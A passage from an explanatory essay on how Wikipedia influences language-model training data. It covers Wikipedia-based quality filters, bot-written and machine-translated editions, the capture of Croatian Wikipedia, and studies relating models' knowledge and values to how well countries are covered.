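Older methods were more likely to pass on Wikipedia's topics too. In the CCNet pipeline (2020), Wenzek and colleagues trained a simple language model on each language's Wikipedia and used it to calculate the perplexity of web pages:

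perplexity = exp[−(1/N) Σ log p_i]

Here N is the number of tokens on the page and p_i is the probability that the model gave to token i. If every token on a page had a probability of 1/100, the page's perplexity is 100, and if every token had a probability of 1/1,000, it is 1,000. Pages that resemble Wikipedia have low perplexity. An encyclopedic style lowers it, and so do familiar names and subjects. The developers of XLM-R filtered their web text this way. Arora and colleagues contrasted XLM-R with two models trained only on Wikipedia, but XLM-R itself learned from pages chosen partly for their resemblance to Wikipedia.

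For the first LLaMA, Meta also trained a classifier to distinguish pages that Wikipedia cites from random pages, and discarded pages that didn't resemble the cited ones. Wikipedia editors' choice of sources therefore also affected which web pages the model was trained on. If editors cite British newspapers more often than Nigerian ones, such a classifier may learn to favour pages that resemble British newspapers. Meta's report on Llama 3 describes a similar classifier.

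Other recent English corpora use different standards. For FineWeb-Edu (2024), Hugging Face had a language model rate pages for their educational value, then trained a classifier on the ratings. DataComp-LM (2024) selected pages that resemble answers to instructions or posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things simply. But FineWeb2 still bases its cutoffs on Wikipedia, and it supplied much of the non-English text for Apertus, the open Swiss model.

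Using Wikipedia as a filtering standard works badly in languages whose edition is poor. Penedo and colleagues found so much English in some editions that English words appeared on their lists of those languages' most common words. Software wrote most of the articles in the Cebuano edition, and their lines end in punctuation unusually often. A cutoff based on that edition could reject pages written by Cebuano speakers because a smaller share of their lines end in punctuation.

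### Whose writing do filters keep?

In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan and colleagues (2022) applied a copy of GPT-3's quality filter to articles from American high school newspapers. OpenAI's examples of good text for the original filter included Wikipedia, books and web pages that Reddit users recommended. Student articles from larger schools in richer, more urban and better-educated areas were more likely to pass. The filter's scores didn't match other measures of quality, such as factual accuracy or literary awards.

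Simple word lists can be just as selective. The English corpus C4 excludes pages with any word from a list of obscene and sexual terms. Dodge and colleagues found that this filter removed 42% of documents that were probably in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6% of those in white-aligned English. They identified the dialects with software, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the differences are too large to dismiss.

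Both studies compare groups within the United States. *AboutMe* (Lucy et al., 2024) looks beyond it, applying ten filters to the pages on which website owners describe themselves. Language identification missed some English text from certain parts of the world, and some quality filters mainly selected for topic. A Nigerian's page in English may therefore be removed because the software doesn't recognise the language, or because the page's subject is unusual among the filter's examples.

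These effects are a problem for the country map. Even if people in Nigeria and Ghana write about the same things, a filter can remove more of one country's pages than the other's. It can also make the remaining pages more alike across all countries by selecting educated writers and formal prose.

### Editions with too few speakers

Wikipedia's own failures are worst where few editors speak the language well. Sverker Johansson is a Swede who isn't fluent in Cebuano, though his wife is a native speaker. His program, Lsjbot, created most of the Cebuano edition from databases. In 2015, about 96% of the edition's articles were about living things and 3% were about towns and other communities.

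*How Good is Your Wikipedia?* (Tatariya, Kulmizev and colleagues, 2024) filtered every edition except English as if it were ordinary web text. The filters removed characters from the wrong script, then exact duplicates, and then near-duplicates with a similarity above 0.85. Together they removed 29% of all articles but only 12% of the characters, because most of the rejected articles were short. Removing near-duplicates cut 80% of the articles in the Cebuano edition, 58% in the Vietnamese, 47% in the Swedish and 35% in the Dutch. This step tended to remove more from editions with more bot-written articles (ρ = 0.63).

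Removing exact duplicates eliminated almost 60% of the Yoruba edition's 33,819 articles. Many of the duplicates contained only the Yoruba word for "reference". But an edition's size is a poor guide to its quality. The best of the researchers' four quality groups included 113 editions in the least-resourced languages, while the Basque edition was in the third group despite its committed community.

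According to Tatariya and colleagues, the unfiltered articles from Cebuano and several other bot-heavy editions seem to have been in the training data of mBERT, one of the models that Arora and colleagues tested for values. A pipeline like FineWeb2's would remove most of the repetition but keep one article from each set of near-duplicates.

Removing duplicates is less effective against the imitation Scots in the Scots edition. In 2020, people discovered that an American teenager who didn't speak Scots had written nearly 23,000 articles, at least a third of the edition, in what was largely English spelled to imitate a Scottish accent. Volunteers deleted most of them, and the edition shrank from about 55,000 articles in 2018 to about 34,000 today. But mBERT, whose languages include Scots, came out in 2018, before the cleanup, so its training data almost certainly included some of this text.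 A language identifier trained on the same articles could also learn to classify imitation Scots as Scots.

Machine translation has made such articles much easier to produce. In MIT Technology Review's *How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral* (2025), volunteers who work on four African-language editions, and know them well, estimated that 40–60% of their articles were uncorrected machine translations. The magazine's audit of the edition in Inuktitut, a language of northern Canada, found machine-translated passages in more than two-thirds of the pages longer than several sentences. In a language with little other text, a model may learn the translator's mistakes and repeat them when people use it to write more articles.

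The Greenlandic edition is an extreme case. MIT Technology Review reports that Kenneth Wehr, who grew up in Germany, took it over about four years earlier and began by deleting almost everything. Only one or two Greenlanders had contributed in two decades, and later AI tools kept producing nonsense. The edition has since closed. Greenlandic wasn't among mBERT's languages, but the crawls behind FineWeb2 run from 2013 to 2024 and may include some articles captured before they were deleted.

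### The capture of the Croatian edition

From at least 2011 to 2020, a group of nationalist administrators controlled the Croatian edition and blocked people who disagreed with them. One administrator, known as Kubura, used about eighty false accounts. Croatia's fascist Ustaše regime ran a concentration camp at Jasenovac during the Second World War. The edition's article on Jasenovac called it a "collection camp" and a labour camp, and played down the number of victims.

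The Wikimedia Foundation commissioned an outside expert to investigate. *Croatian Wikipedia* (Smallbones, 2021) summarises the expert's assessment, which partly blamed the decision to split the Serbo-Croatian edition from 2003 onwards. The split let people sort themselves by political outlook, whereas Spaniards, Mexicans and Argentines have to agree with one another on the Spanish edition. The expert recommended choosing administrators jointly with the related editions and considering a full merger. The Foundation's head of trust and safety admitted that it had not adequately understood some of the risks.

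The split can't be the whole explanation, because it also produced the Serbian and Bosnian editions. *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community* (2023) compares all four editions and attributes their different outcomes to how each governed itself. *A new paper on the risk of nationalist governance capture* describes the Croatian takeover as an apparent outlier, although others have documented nationalist bias in the Serbian edition as well.

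Most Croatian Wikipedia articles had nothing to do with the dispute. In 2011, early in the takeover, Kubelka and Šoštarić had 24 experts compare 250 articles with their counterparts in the national encyclopedia. The experts judged 91% of the Wikipedia articles neutral, compared with 98% of the encyclopedia's. A model could therefore learn ordinary facts about Croatia from the edition and still get a distorted account of the war.

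Croatian was one of mBERT's languages, and the model was released while the group was still in control. The Wikipedia data for the first LLaMA covered 20 languages, including Croatian. That data dates from the summer of 2022, after the worst administrators had lost their positions, but volunteers may not have rewritten every article by then.

Web filters would have removed few of the distorted articles, because they were in fluent Croatian and weren't copies of one another. The clusters would not have revealed the problem either, because they put Croatian and Serbian editors together on both maps and don't show what the editors wrote. A model that expressed Croatian nationalist views because of these articles would reflect the views of a small group of administrators, not those of a typical Croat in the World Values Survey.

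### Does cleaning Wikipedia improve a model?

Tatariya and colleagues trained small models on the original and the cleaned articles in 50 languages, then had them sort texts by topic. In most languages, the scores differed by less than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. The Cebuano model improved by 12% after losing most of its training articles. When the researchers instead removed the same number of articles at random, the models did worse on average, so the filters had mostly removed text of little value.

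Removing too much text can hurt a model, as happened with Acehnese, an Indonesian language. Its Wikipedia edition had only about 13,000 articles, and the filters removed 54% of them. The score of a model trained from scratch fell by 0.12. But XLM-R, which had already been trained on many other languages, scored 0.08 higher with the cleaned text than with the uncleaned text. A model already trained on other languages can apparently do more with a small amount of clean text than one trained from scratch.

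These tests measured skill in a language, so they don't show whether cleaning affects what a model knows about a country. Thousands of nearly identical articles on Vietnamese villages may add little to a model's Vietnamese, but they may be its only source for a particular village's name. Removing near-duplicates discards such an article as a copy, even though the village's name and population are different.

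### AI-written articles

Large editions have the people to deal with most bad articles, but they too now contain text from language models. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Wikipedia in the Era of LLMs*, estimated how much such models had influenced English articles in eight subjects by January 2025. They first had GPT-4o-mini revise older articles to see which words it used more or less often. If the revision changes a word's frequency by a proportion r, its expected frequency without AI is f* and its actual frequency is f, then the estimate from that word alone is

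η = (f − f*) / (f* × r)

Suppose GPT-4o-mini makes a word 50% more common when it revises text, and the word appears 1,005 times instead of the expected 1,000. Revising all the text would have added 500 uses, so the 5 extra uses suggest that the model revised about 1% of it. Huang and colleagues combined many words and corrected for changes that had begun before 2023. Their estimate was about 1% in some subjects, but it varied with the choice of words, and people may also have started to write more like chatbots.

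The share is higher among new articles. Brooks and colleagues (2024) ran AI detectors on about 3,000 English articles created in August 2024 and estimated that roughly 5% contained substantial AI-written text. Detectors make mistakes, so that figure is approximate. The two estimates are compatible because new articles are only a small part of the encyclopedia.

In March 2026, the English edition banned the use of language models to write or rewrite articles, with exceptions for copyediting one's own text and translating from other editions. The ban doesn't apply to other editions, which make their own rules. Since October 2026, all editions have shown a warning when someone pastes text that carries traces of a chatbot.

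Translation affects the clusters most. If editors use AI to translate thousands of English articles into Yoruba or Inuktitut, speakers of those languages will seem to share English speakers' interests, even if hardly any of them chose the topics. Samoilenko and colleagues could exclude articles by registered bots from their map, but a person who pastes in a machine translation looks like any other editor. A new map of the editions would therefore partly show which languages people translate from. A model trained on the translations would see more Yoruba text but wouldn't necessarily learn more about Nigeria.

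## Does a model know more about countries that Wikipedia covers well?

Language models generally know more about countries that appear often in their training text, and those countries tend to have good Wikipedia coverage too. It is much harder to tell whether Wikipedia has its own effect. A direct test would measure a model's accuracy on questions about each country, then regress it on both the country's Wikipedia coverage and the number of other web documents that name it. None of the studies discussed here compares a model's answers with both Wikipedia coverage and other web text. They use a country's income, the number of documents in a corpus, or the existence of a Wikipedia article instead.

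*Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs* (2025) describes two benchmarks on which models, as usual, knew more about some countries than others. On WorldBench, which tests recall of countries' economic statistics, models made far more errors about poorer countries. On TiEBe, which tests knowledge of notable events, they recalled events in the United States much better than events in France or Brazil. Neither result isolates the effect of Wikipedia coverage, because rich countries have more web text of every kind. TiEBe is also partly circular as a test of Wikipedia coverage, because it takes its events from Wikipedia's summaries of past years.

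### Tracing answers to training documents

In *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora*, Li, Goel and colleagues (2024) searched a model's training text for the source of its answers. They used OLMo-7B, a predecessor of Olmo 3, because anyone can search its training corpus, Dolma. They had the model complete sentences about what a neighbour from each of 110 cultures, nearly all of them countries, probably likes to eat or is probably wearing. They collected 300 completions for each culture and topic, which together named 2,370 different foods and 1,002 items of clothing.

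If the model names a kimono for a Japanese neighbour, it may have learned the connection from text about Japan, or it may name kimonos for half of Asia. To find out, Li and colleagues looked for documents that connect the item with the culture. They first measured how far a document concentrates on one culture:

s = log₂[n_C / (n_other + ε)]

Here n_C is the number of times the document mentions the culture, n_other is the number of mentions of all other cultures, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The result is about 0 if the culture has as many mentions as all the others combined. A document with a value of 0 or more counts as a connection if the culture and the item appear within 2,048 tokens of each other, the longest passage the model could process at once. If the value is between −1 and 0, they must appear within two sentences of each other.

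The contribution score is then a simple share:

contribution score = documents connecting the item with the culture / all documents containing the item

Li and colleagues compared these scores across all the cultures for which the model had named the item. They classified the item as memorised for a culture if that culture's score was at least 2.6 standard deviations above the average. For items that the model named for five cultures or fewer, they chose the culture with the highest score, provided that score exceeded 1/110.

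The cut-off works well for items that belong to one country but badly for items that several countries share. Suppose the model names a dish for 20 cultures. If one culture has a high score and the other 19 have the same low score, the high score is 4.4 standard deviations above the average. If two cultures have equally high scores, each is 3.0 above it. With three, each is 2.4 above it, which is too low for the dish to count as memorised for any of them. Countries in a cluster might have such regional dishes in common.

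Cultures with more documents in the corpus had more memorised items, with a rank correlation of 0.67 for food and 0.54 for clothing. Of the 110 cultures, 97 had at least one memorised food, but only 45 had any memorised clothing. The average was about 11 foods and two items of clothing. Lowering the cut-off to 2 hardly changed the correlations. Li and colleagues explain the pattern with earlier research on forgetting, which found that a model loses a fact during training unless the fact comes up again soon enough.

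These correlations support the general link between quantity of text and knowledge, but the documents come from the whole corpus, not just Wikipedia. They are therefore evidence for document count, one of the simpler measures that the clusters have to predict better than. Squaring the correlations suggests that document counts account for about 45% of the variation in the food ranking and 29% in the clothing ranking. Wikipedia coverage might explain some of the rest, but Li and colleagues did not test this.

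The number of memorised items is also an imperfect measure of what a model knows. On average, 79% of the food completions and 91% of the clothing completions named generic items such as chicken or T-shirts, which the model produced for at least half of all cultures. Memorised items made up only 4% of completions for food and 1% for clothing. Mexico had the highest share of memorised items for food, at 42%. The United States is one of the most frequently mentioned countries in the corpus, yet only 3% of its clothing completions contained a memorised item. Most of the others named things like jeans and T-shirts, which accurately describe what Americans wear.

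### Do the model's mix-ups follow the clusters?

In about 11% of food completions and 4% of clothing completions, the model named an item memorised for a different culture. These cases are the closest available test of whether a model confuses countries in the same co-editing cluster.

Li and colleagues examined four items in detail. The table compares these items with Karimi and colleagues' 18 country clusters. The third column gives the country for which the model named the item most often, excluding the country in the second column.

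| Item | Memorised for | Most often also named for | Same cluster? | Other countries, same cluster | Other countries, different cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimono | Japan | South Korea | Yes | None | Italy, Kenya, El Salvador |
| Biryani | India | Pakistan | Yes | Bangladesh, Iran | Singapore |
| Hijab | Iran | Saudi Arabia | Yes | Iraq, Pakistan, Egypt | Indonesia |
| Churrasco (grilled meat) | Brazil | Chile | No | None | Peru, Colombia, Uruguay |

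Three of the four main pairs share a cluster, and so do eight of all 17 pairs. If the model had chosen the other countries at random, only about two of the 17 would. But geographical regions match the pairs at least as well as the clusters do. Li and colleagues also sort their cultures into regions, such as Latin America and South Asia, and nine of the 17 pairs fall within a single region if Iraq counts as Middle Eastern. The regions do better on churrasco, because Brazil shares a cluster with Portugal and Angola but its way of grilling meat is South American.

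Four items can only illustrate the question, especially since the researchers picked them as examples. Of the four main pairs, only the Korean kimono is clearly wrong. Many women in Saudi Arabia wear a hijab, biryani is a popular dish in Pakistan, and Chileans eat churrasco too. A proper test of confusion would have to allow for these real similarities.

The documents that mention both countries give some idea of how the mix-ups arise. Those about kimonos in Japan and South Korea often covered fashion and art, while those about biryani in India and Pakistan mostly covered recipes and restaurants. A web page that covers two countries together could teach a model to connect them. But co-editing doesn't require such a page, since German and Austrian editors can both work on an article about a singer without mentioning each other's country.

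Mix-ups can also run more in one direction than the other, which clusters don't capture. A cluster containing Japan and South Korea might predict that the model will mix them up, but not that kimonos will turn up in Korea more often than Korean dress in Japan. The more documents about food or clothing a culture had in the corpus, the more often the model named items it had memorised for that culture when writing about other cultures (ρ = 0.72 for food and 0.76 for clothing). The model also gave more foods from elsewhere to cultures with fewer documents about food (ρ = −0.52), but there was almost no such relationship for clothing. Li and colleagues list ten cultures that had an especially large effect on the clothing result. For six of them, including Zambia, Macau and Nicaragua, the borrowed clothing came most often from the United States, though it appeared in no more than 1% of their completions.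 None of those three shares a cluster with the United States.

### Topics that reach English

A country's own Wikipedia edition may matter less than whether its topics also have an article in English. Haneda, Kishinami and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence in *WikiOriginQA*. They assumed that a topic belongs to the culture whose language edition covered it first. For example, they would expect an article about a Japanese hot spring to appear first in Japanese. They used Wikidata to match articles about the same topic across 342 editions, then compared when the articles were created.

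The method requires languages that can each be matched to one country, so the researchers looked for languages that are official in exactly one member state of the United Nations. They found 75 and chose eight. For each language, they sampled 1,000 topics and had GPT-5 write a question from each topic's article, with the article's title as the answer. They then translated the questions into English and kept only those that GPT-5 gave top marks on all seven quality criteria. Of the 108 Japanese questions that remained, 96 were about topics that originated in Japan.

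| Language of the first article | Questions | Topics that also have an English article | GPT-5's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 120 | All | 65% |
| Afrikaans | 81 | 30% | 41% |
| Estonian | 43 | 23% | 37% |
| Pashto | 26 | 12% | 35% |
| Slovak | 45 | 31% | 29% |
| Japanese | 108 | 18% | 27% |
| Catalan | 98 | 16% | 22% |
| Ukrainian | 41 | 7% | 20% |
| Georgian | 61 | 13% | 11% |

GPT-5 was far ahead of the other models in the study. Qwen3-235B, a large open model, answered 17% of the English questions and 7% of the Japanese ones. GPT-5 came out in 2025, and newer models may well do better.

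Accuracy was generally higher for languages whose topics more often had an English article. The rank correlation across the eight non-English languages is 0.60, which is not statistically significant with so few languages. It rises to 0.86 without Pashto, which had only 26 questions. The method also misclassified Luxembourg as a Pashto topic because a Wikidata link was missing.

The same pattern appears within a language. GPT-5 answered about 10 of the 19 Japanese questions whose topic had an English Wikipedia article, but only 19 of the other 89. For Afrikaans, it answered 13 of the 24 questions with an English article and 20 of the 57 without one. The Afrikaans difference could easily be due to chance, while the Japanese one probably isn't.

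Haneda and colleagues warn that topics with an English article may be easier for a model to answer questions about. A topic that interests English-speaking editors is probably more famous, so it will also appear in more news stories, travel guides and databases. In that case, the English article would be a sign of fame, not the reason the model knows the answer. One could test this by comparing topics with and without English articles that appear equally often on the web.

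The scoring may also exaggerate the gap. When a topic had an English article, the researchers added its title to the accepted answers, so correct answers about other topics were more likely to be marked wrong over a difference in spelling. The researchers checked by hand the 79 GPT-5 answers to Japanese questions that had been marked wrong, and 14 were right. Even if all 14 were about topics without an English article, accuracy on those topics would rise only to 37%, well below the 53% for topics with one. Spelling could therefore explain up to half of the gap.

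These results don't fit the edition clusters very well. Ukrainian shares a cluster with Russian and Polish, which both have plenty of web text, while Afrikaans shares one with Amharic. Yet GPT-5 did twice as well on Afrikaans topics as on Ukrainian ones. Haneda and colleagues attribute this to English also being an official language in South Africa, which makes information in Afrikaans more likely to reach English. The edition map can't predict this because English isn't in any of its clusters.

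Accuracy on randomly chosen articles also isn't a fair measure of how well a model knows a country. The Japanese edition is far larger than the Afrikaans one, so a random Japanese article is more likely to be about an obscure painter or a minor river. GPT-5's lower score on Japanese topics doesn't mean it knows less about Japan than about South Africa.

Haneda and colleagues' method can't compare Spain with Mexico, because Spanish isn't the language of a single country. They considered identifying a topic's region from editors' IP addresses but decided against it, partly because Wikipedia has begun to hide those addresses.

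### Whose version of the facts?

A model may know a topic only from English writing about it. In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) had 27 models write in English about 155 topics, including historical events and public figures from 12 countries. They split the texts into about 70 million claims and grouped those with the same meaning. For eight countries, they then checked which claims appeared in the English Wikipedia article and which appeared in the local-language one.

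They measured the variety of the matching claims with a formula that ecologists use for species. If p_i is the share of claims with meaning i, then

D = exp(−Σ p_i ln p_i)

If a model makes four different claims equally often, D is 4. If one claim makes up 97% of what it writes and the other three make up 1% each, D is about 1.2.

For five of the eight countries, the models' texts contained a significantly greater variety of claims from the English article than from the local one. The local article had no significant lead for any country. The variety of matching claims was greatest for American topics.

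This result fits the idea that models learn about countries mainly from English text, but the study's design also favours English. The researchers wrote their prompts in English and chose only topics with a reasonably good English Wikipedia article. A longer English article would also give the models more claims to match. The result would be more convincing if it also held for topics whose local article is longer than the English one, or for the same questions asked in the local language.

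A shortage of text about a country did not make the models' answers less varied overall. Without access to a search engine, they produced about as many different claims for most countries, and more for Ethiopia, Saudi Arabia and Brazil. More varied answers are not necessarily more accurate, though, because invented claims also increase D.

### Frequent words and well-known places

Counting how often a name appears in a corpus can misrepresent how much text there is about a place. In *On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models*, Naous and Xu (2025) collected 58,086 names associated with Arab or Western culture, including people, foods, places and sports clubs. They inserted the names into matching Arabic and English texts and asked models to pick them out. The models' training data was not public, so the researchers estimated each name's frequency from the multilingual corpus mC4.

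Models did best with names that appeared roughly 1,000 to 100,000 times. They often did poorly on names that appeared fewer than ten times, but they also did worse on names that appeared more than a million times. The drop above a million was much steeper in Arabic than in English. Many of the most frequent Arabic names are also ordinary words. *Makloube*, for example, is a popular dish, but the word also means "flipped". Other names look like common words in Persian or Urdu, which use the same script.

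Llama 3.3 70B correctly identified 81% of Arab place names in Arabic, compared with 96% of Western ones. In English, it identified 99% of the Arab names and almost 100% of the Western ones. The larger models identified only about 70% of the most frequent Arab place names that had another meaning, but nearly 90% of those that didn't. The way models divide text into tokens probably makes the problem worse. A very common word often becomes a single token, so the model starts from the same token whether the word refers to a dish or to something flipped over.

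Naous and Xu tested whether a model could recognise a place's name in a text, not whether it knew anything about the place, so their results don't show that models know less about frequently mentioned Arab towns. They also found that the word count for a town's name can be much higher than the number of times people wrote about the town.

English country names cause similar trouble. Georgia and Jordan are on Li and colleagues' list of cultures, but Georgia is also an American state and Jordan is a common first name. A search for "Georgia" could count a recipe from Atlanta as text about the country. Counting links to a country's Wikipedia article would avoid much of this confusion, because Wikipedia's editors link the word to either the country or the state, but this only works for text on Wikipedia itself.

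### What encyclopedias leave out

Models seem better at the kind of facts that encyclopedias cover than at popular culture. Mosolova and Seddah (2026), in *When Trivia Is Not Trivial*, tested 30 open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on four-choice questions from a quiz website, where guessing would score 25%. On 8,640 questions in French, the models did best on subjects such as history and geography and worst on music, films, celebrities and news. For example, Ministral-8B scored 27 percentage points lower on music than on history.

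All 30 models gave the correct diameter of a huge golden sphere in the Indian town of Auroville, but only four correctly identified what was on the pin that Katniss, the heroine of *The Hunger Games*, got from a merchant. Mosolova and Seddah suggest that encyclopedias and educational websites repeat historical facts more often than details like the pin's design. However, they didn't compare the questions with Wikipedia, which has many articles about films and singers.

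The weak subjects are a problem for the country clusters because the clusters depend partly on popular culture, such as singers and television hosts. A cluster might still predict which singers a model has heard of, but there would be less knowledge to predict than in history or geography.

Larger models scored better but were weak in the same subjects. In a preliminary experiment, two smaller models improved when they could use a search tool. Search makes the pretraining text less important, but it can have its own geographical bias. When Wright and colleagues gave models results from a search in the United States, the variety of claims increased more for American topics than for topics from many other countries.

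The quiz also shows that comparing scores between parts of the world can be misleading. The models did better on questions about Africa than about Europe, even though Europe has far more web text and Wikipedia articles. The African questions included well-known subjects such as ancient Egypt, while the European ones included French cheeses, Belgian beers and forgotten comedians. A place with more coverage can get harder questions because question writers have more obscure details to choose from. A regression of accuracy on Wikipedia coverage would therefore need questions of similar difficulty for every country. Otherwise, more coverage could appear to make models worse.

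Models have also learned about many things that Wikipedia doesn't cover. For *LLMPEDIA*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had GPT-5-mini write an encyclopedia from memory. The model started with an article on the American engineer Vannevar Bush, then wrote articles on the subjects it had linked to, and continued until it had written about a million. In a random sample, about 43% of the subjects had no Wikipedia article.

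Some of those subjects may not exist, so the researchers checked a sample against other reliable websites. For subjects missing from Wikipedia, these sites supported 58% of the model's claims and contradicted fewer than 1%. The researchers found too little evidence to judge the rest. Another language model made these judgements and may have made mistakes. Even so, the model had clearly learned a good deal about subjects that have no Wikipedia article, perhaps from other sources. Wikipedia coverage can therefore help estimate what a model knows about a country, but it doesn't set an upper limit.

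### Facts learned in one language

It matters which Wikipedia edition covers a topic, because models can't use every fact equally well in every language. An article in Japanese may help someone who asks in English somewhat less than someone who asks in Japanese.

Mosolova and Seddah asked 3,300 of their quiz questions in six languages. The average score was 51% in English and French, and 45% to 47% in Italian, German, Spanish and Dutch. The largest version of Apertus scored 67% in French and 63% in English, although its training data contained much more English than French. The questions came from a French quiz website, so French text may have covered more of the answers. Llama 3.1 8B, however, scored three points lower in French than in English, and six to eight points lower than in English in the other four languages.

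Haneda and colleagues found a similar effect with GPT-5. Its accuracy on Japanese topics rose from 27% when they asked in English to 37% when they asked in Japanese. Part of the improvement may come from the model being able to answer in Japanese characters, which avoids the spelling problem. For Afrikaans topics, accuracy rose only from 41% to 43%.

When the questions were asked in the original language, topics with an English article still had a large advantage for Japanese (68% compared with 30% for topics without one), but almost none for Afrikaans (46% compared with 42%). An English article may help a model answer in English about something it has otherwise learned in Afrikaans, but with only 24 such topics, this is little more than a guess.

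None of these studies checked whether facts pass more easily between languages in the same co-editing cluster. A useful test would take facts that have an article in Catalan but not in Spanish or English, ask a model about them in all three languages, and check whether it answers more accurately in Spanish than in English. Because Spanish and Catalan are closely related, a fair comparison would also need a close relative of Catalan outside the cluster, such as Italian.

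### Knowing the country but answering for another

A model can also know the right answer for a country but fail to give it because the question doesn't say which country it means. Branco, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés*, had young Portuguese annotators write 327 questions that anyone who grew up in Portugal should be able to answer. The questions are in Portuguese but don't mention Portugal. One example in their guidelines asks for the year of the republican revolution. Someone from Portugal would say 1910, but Brazil became a republic in 1889.

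Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 36% of the questions correctly. When the researchers told it to assume the context of Portuguese culture, its score rose to 78%. With the same instruction, Llama 70B improved from 26% to 63%. A version of Llama 70B with additional training for European Portuguese started higher, at 40%, but reached only 61%.

When no country is named, scores are low partly because the annotators looked for questions with different answers in other Portuguese-speaking countries, and preferably ones that ChatGPT got wrong. But the same questions became much easier after a single instruction, so the models must already have learned many of the answers.

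Branco and colleagues don't report how many of the wrong answers would have been right for Brazil. If most were, the mix-ups would fit the country map, which puts Portugal and Brazil in the same cluster. But the countries' shared language and Brazil's population, about twenty times Portugal's, could explain them just as well. Testing Angola would help separate these explanations, because it is in the same cluster and also uses Portuguese but probably has much less text online. If models rarely gave Angolan answers to Portuguese questions, the amount of text would be a better guide than the cluster.

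Tests that name the country in every question don't reveal this problem. Branco and colleagues also used 232 questions adapted from Myung and colleagues' *BLEnD*, most of which name the country, and Gemini scored 55% with or without the instruction.

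## Do a model's values resemble those of the countries behind its text?

The evidence on values is weaker than the evidence on knowledge, and no study discussed here compares a model's values with co-editing clusters. In the closest test, from 2022, two models trained only on Wikipedia did not reproduce the differences in values that surveys find between countries. Recent models reproduce these differences much better when the prompt names a country. When it doesn't, most of them lean toward similar values, wherever their developers are based.

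### Models that learned only from Wikipedia

mBERT, XLM and XLM-R, the models that Arora and colleagues tested, are small and old. They predict missing words and can't hold a conversation. The researchers therefore rewrote more than 200 questions from the World Values Survey as sentences with a gap, such as "Having the army rule is very ___", and compared the probabilities of two opposite answers:

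score = log P("good") − log P("bad")

They machine-translated the sentences into 13 languages, each representing one country. For each of 11 subjects, they ranked the countries by the model's scores and by people's survey answers, then calculated Spearman's rank correlation between the two rankings. The table shows these correlations, and the last column shows how well the two Wikipedia models agreed with each other.

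| Subject | mBERT and survey | XLM and survey | XLM-R and survey | mBERT and XLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.51 |
| Security | 0.38 | −0.22 | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| Political culture | 0.29 | 0.15 | −0.05 | 0.38 |
| Political interest | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Migration | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| Social capital and trust | 0.17 | 0.06 | −0.38 | 0.21 |
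| Religious values | 0.14 | 0.13 | −0.37 | 0.09 |
| Corruption | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.57 |
| Ethical values | 0.04 | −0.02 | 0.03 | 0.61 |
| Happiness | −0.07 | 0.37 | 0.07 | 0.49 |
| Social values | −0.34 | −0.30 | −0.07 | 0.61 |
| Average | 0.15 | 0.06 | −0.01 | 0.43 |

None of the correlations with the survey is statistically significant. With only 13 countries, a correlation has to reach about 0.55 to be significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate relationship. But the average correlations are close to zero, and for ethical values, which include abortion, there is practically no relationship for any model.

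mBERT and XLM both learned from Wikipedia, but they agreed with each other no more than with XLM-R, which learned from web pages. Their average agreement was 0.43, while XLM-R's was 0.44 with XLM and 0.48 with mBERT. This suggests that Wikipedia's text didn't give both models the same values. Arora and colleagues also used a second survey, by Geert Hofstede, which groups countries' values into six dimensions. On two of these, individualism and masculinity, the Wikipedia models tended to rank the countries in opposite orders (−0.14 and −0.41).

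The models agreed with one another more than with people, perhaps because they all completed the same translated sentences. For example, if a language's word for "bad" is rare in all kinds of text, every model will give that country a higher score, whatever its people think of military rule. The translations seem to have been good. In a sample of languages, reviewers gave them an average of 4.73 out of 5 for preserving meaning.

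The researchers also calculated a correlation for each country, across subjects or dimensions. Eight of the 78 correlations were significant, compared with about four expected by chance, and two of the eight were negative.

Arora and colleagues' data could be used to test whether the clusters matter. Four of the 13 countries, Turkey, Iran, Pakistan and Vietnam, have languages in the same cluster on the edition map. mBERT gave significantly different answers for 51% of all pairs of countries. If the clusters matter, that percentage should be lower for pairs among these four, after adjusting for how similar the answers from people in each country are.

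### The amount of web text as a predictor

Kazemi and colleagues had much more success with GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o in 2024. They asked the models 94 survey questions in 21 languages, each time telling them to answer as a citizen of a particular country. They counted an answer as an error if it differed from the country's average by at least half of that average. They then compared each language's error rate with the logarithm of its share of the world's websites.

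That share accounted for 72% of the variation in GPT-4-turbo's error rates and 44% in GPT-4o's (absolute correlations of about 0.85 and 0.66). GPT-4o's error rate was more than five times as high for the languages with the fewest websites as for those with the most.

These results concern the web, not Wikipedia. Languages rank in almost the same order on both, so a count of Wikipedia articles might have predicted the errors nearly as well, but 21 languages are too few to separate such similar predictors. The models also simulated citizens of a named country, so the errors mostly reflect the models' knowledge of what people there think.

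The definition of an error probably exaggerates the relationship between errors and the amount of web text in a language. Survey questions about whether something is justifiable use a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (always). An answer of 3 counts as an error if a country's average is 2, but an answer of 5 does not if the average is 8, although it is three times as far off. Countries such as Nigeria and Ethiopia, whose languages have few websites, probably have low averages on many of these questions. Ethical values were indeed one of three subjects on which the models made many more errors in languages with little web text.

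Kazemi and colleagues also excluded Mandarin, which had an unusually high error rate. Mandarin has many more websites than Hindi or Swahili, so including it would presumably have weakened the correlation. They did not control for national income, and they acknowledge that their results do not show causation.

A country with a widely spoken language may benefit from text written elsewhere. Errors were less common for Kenya and India than the number of websites in Swahili and Hindi would predict, and the researchers suggest that this is because both countries also use English. The relationship between the number of websites in a language and errors became weaker when they left out English, Spanish and Portuguese, which several countries share.

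### Larger and newer tests

Nobody seems to have repeated this regression with models from 2026, but several newer studies also compare accuracy between countries. In *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation*, Jian, Mou and colleagues (2026) used models to simulate 2,420 groups of people, defined by characteristics such as age, sex and education, in 59 countries. The models were more accurate for richer and more technologically advanced countries.

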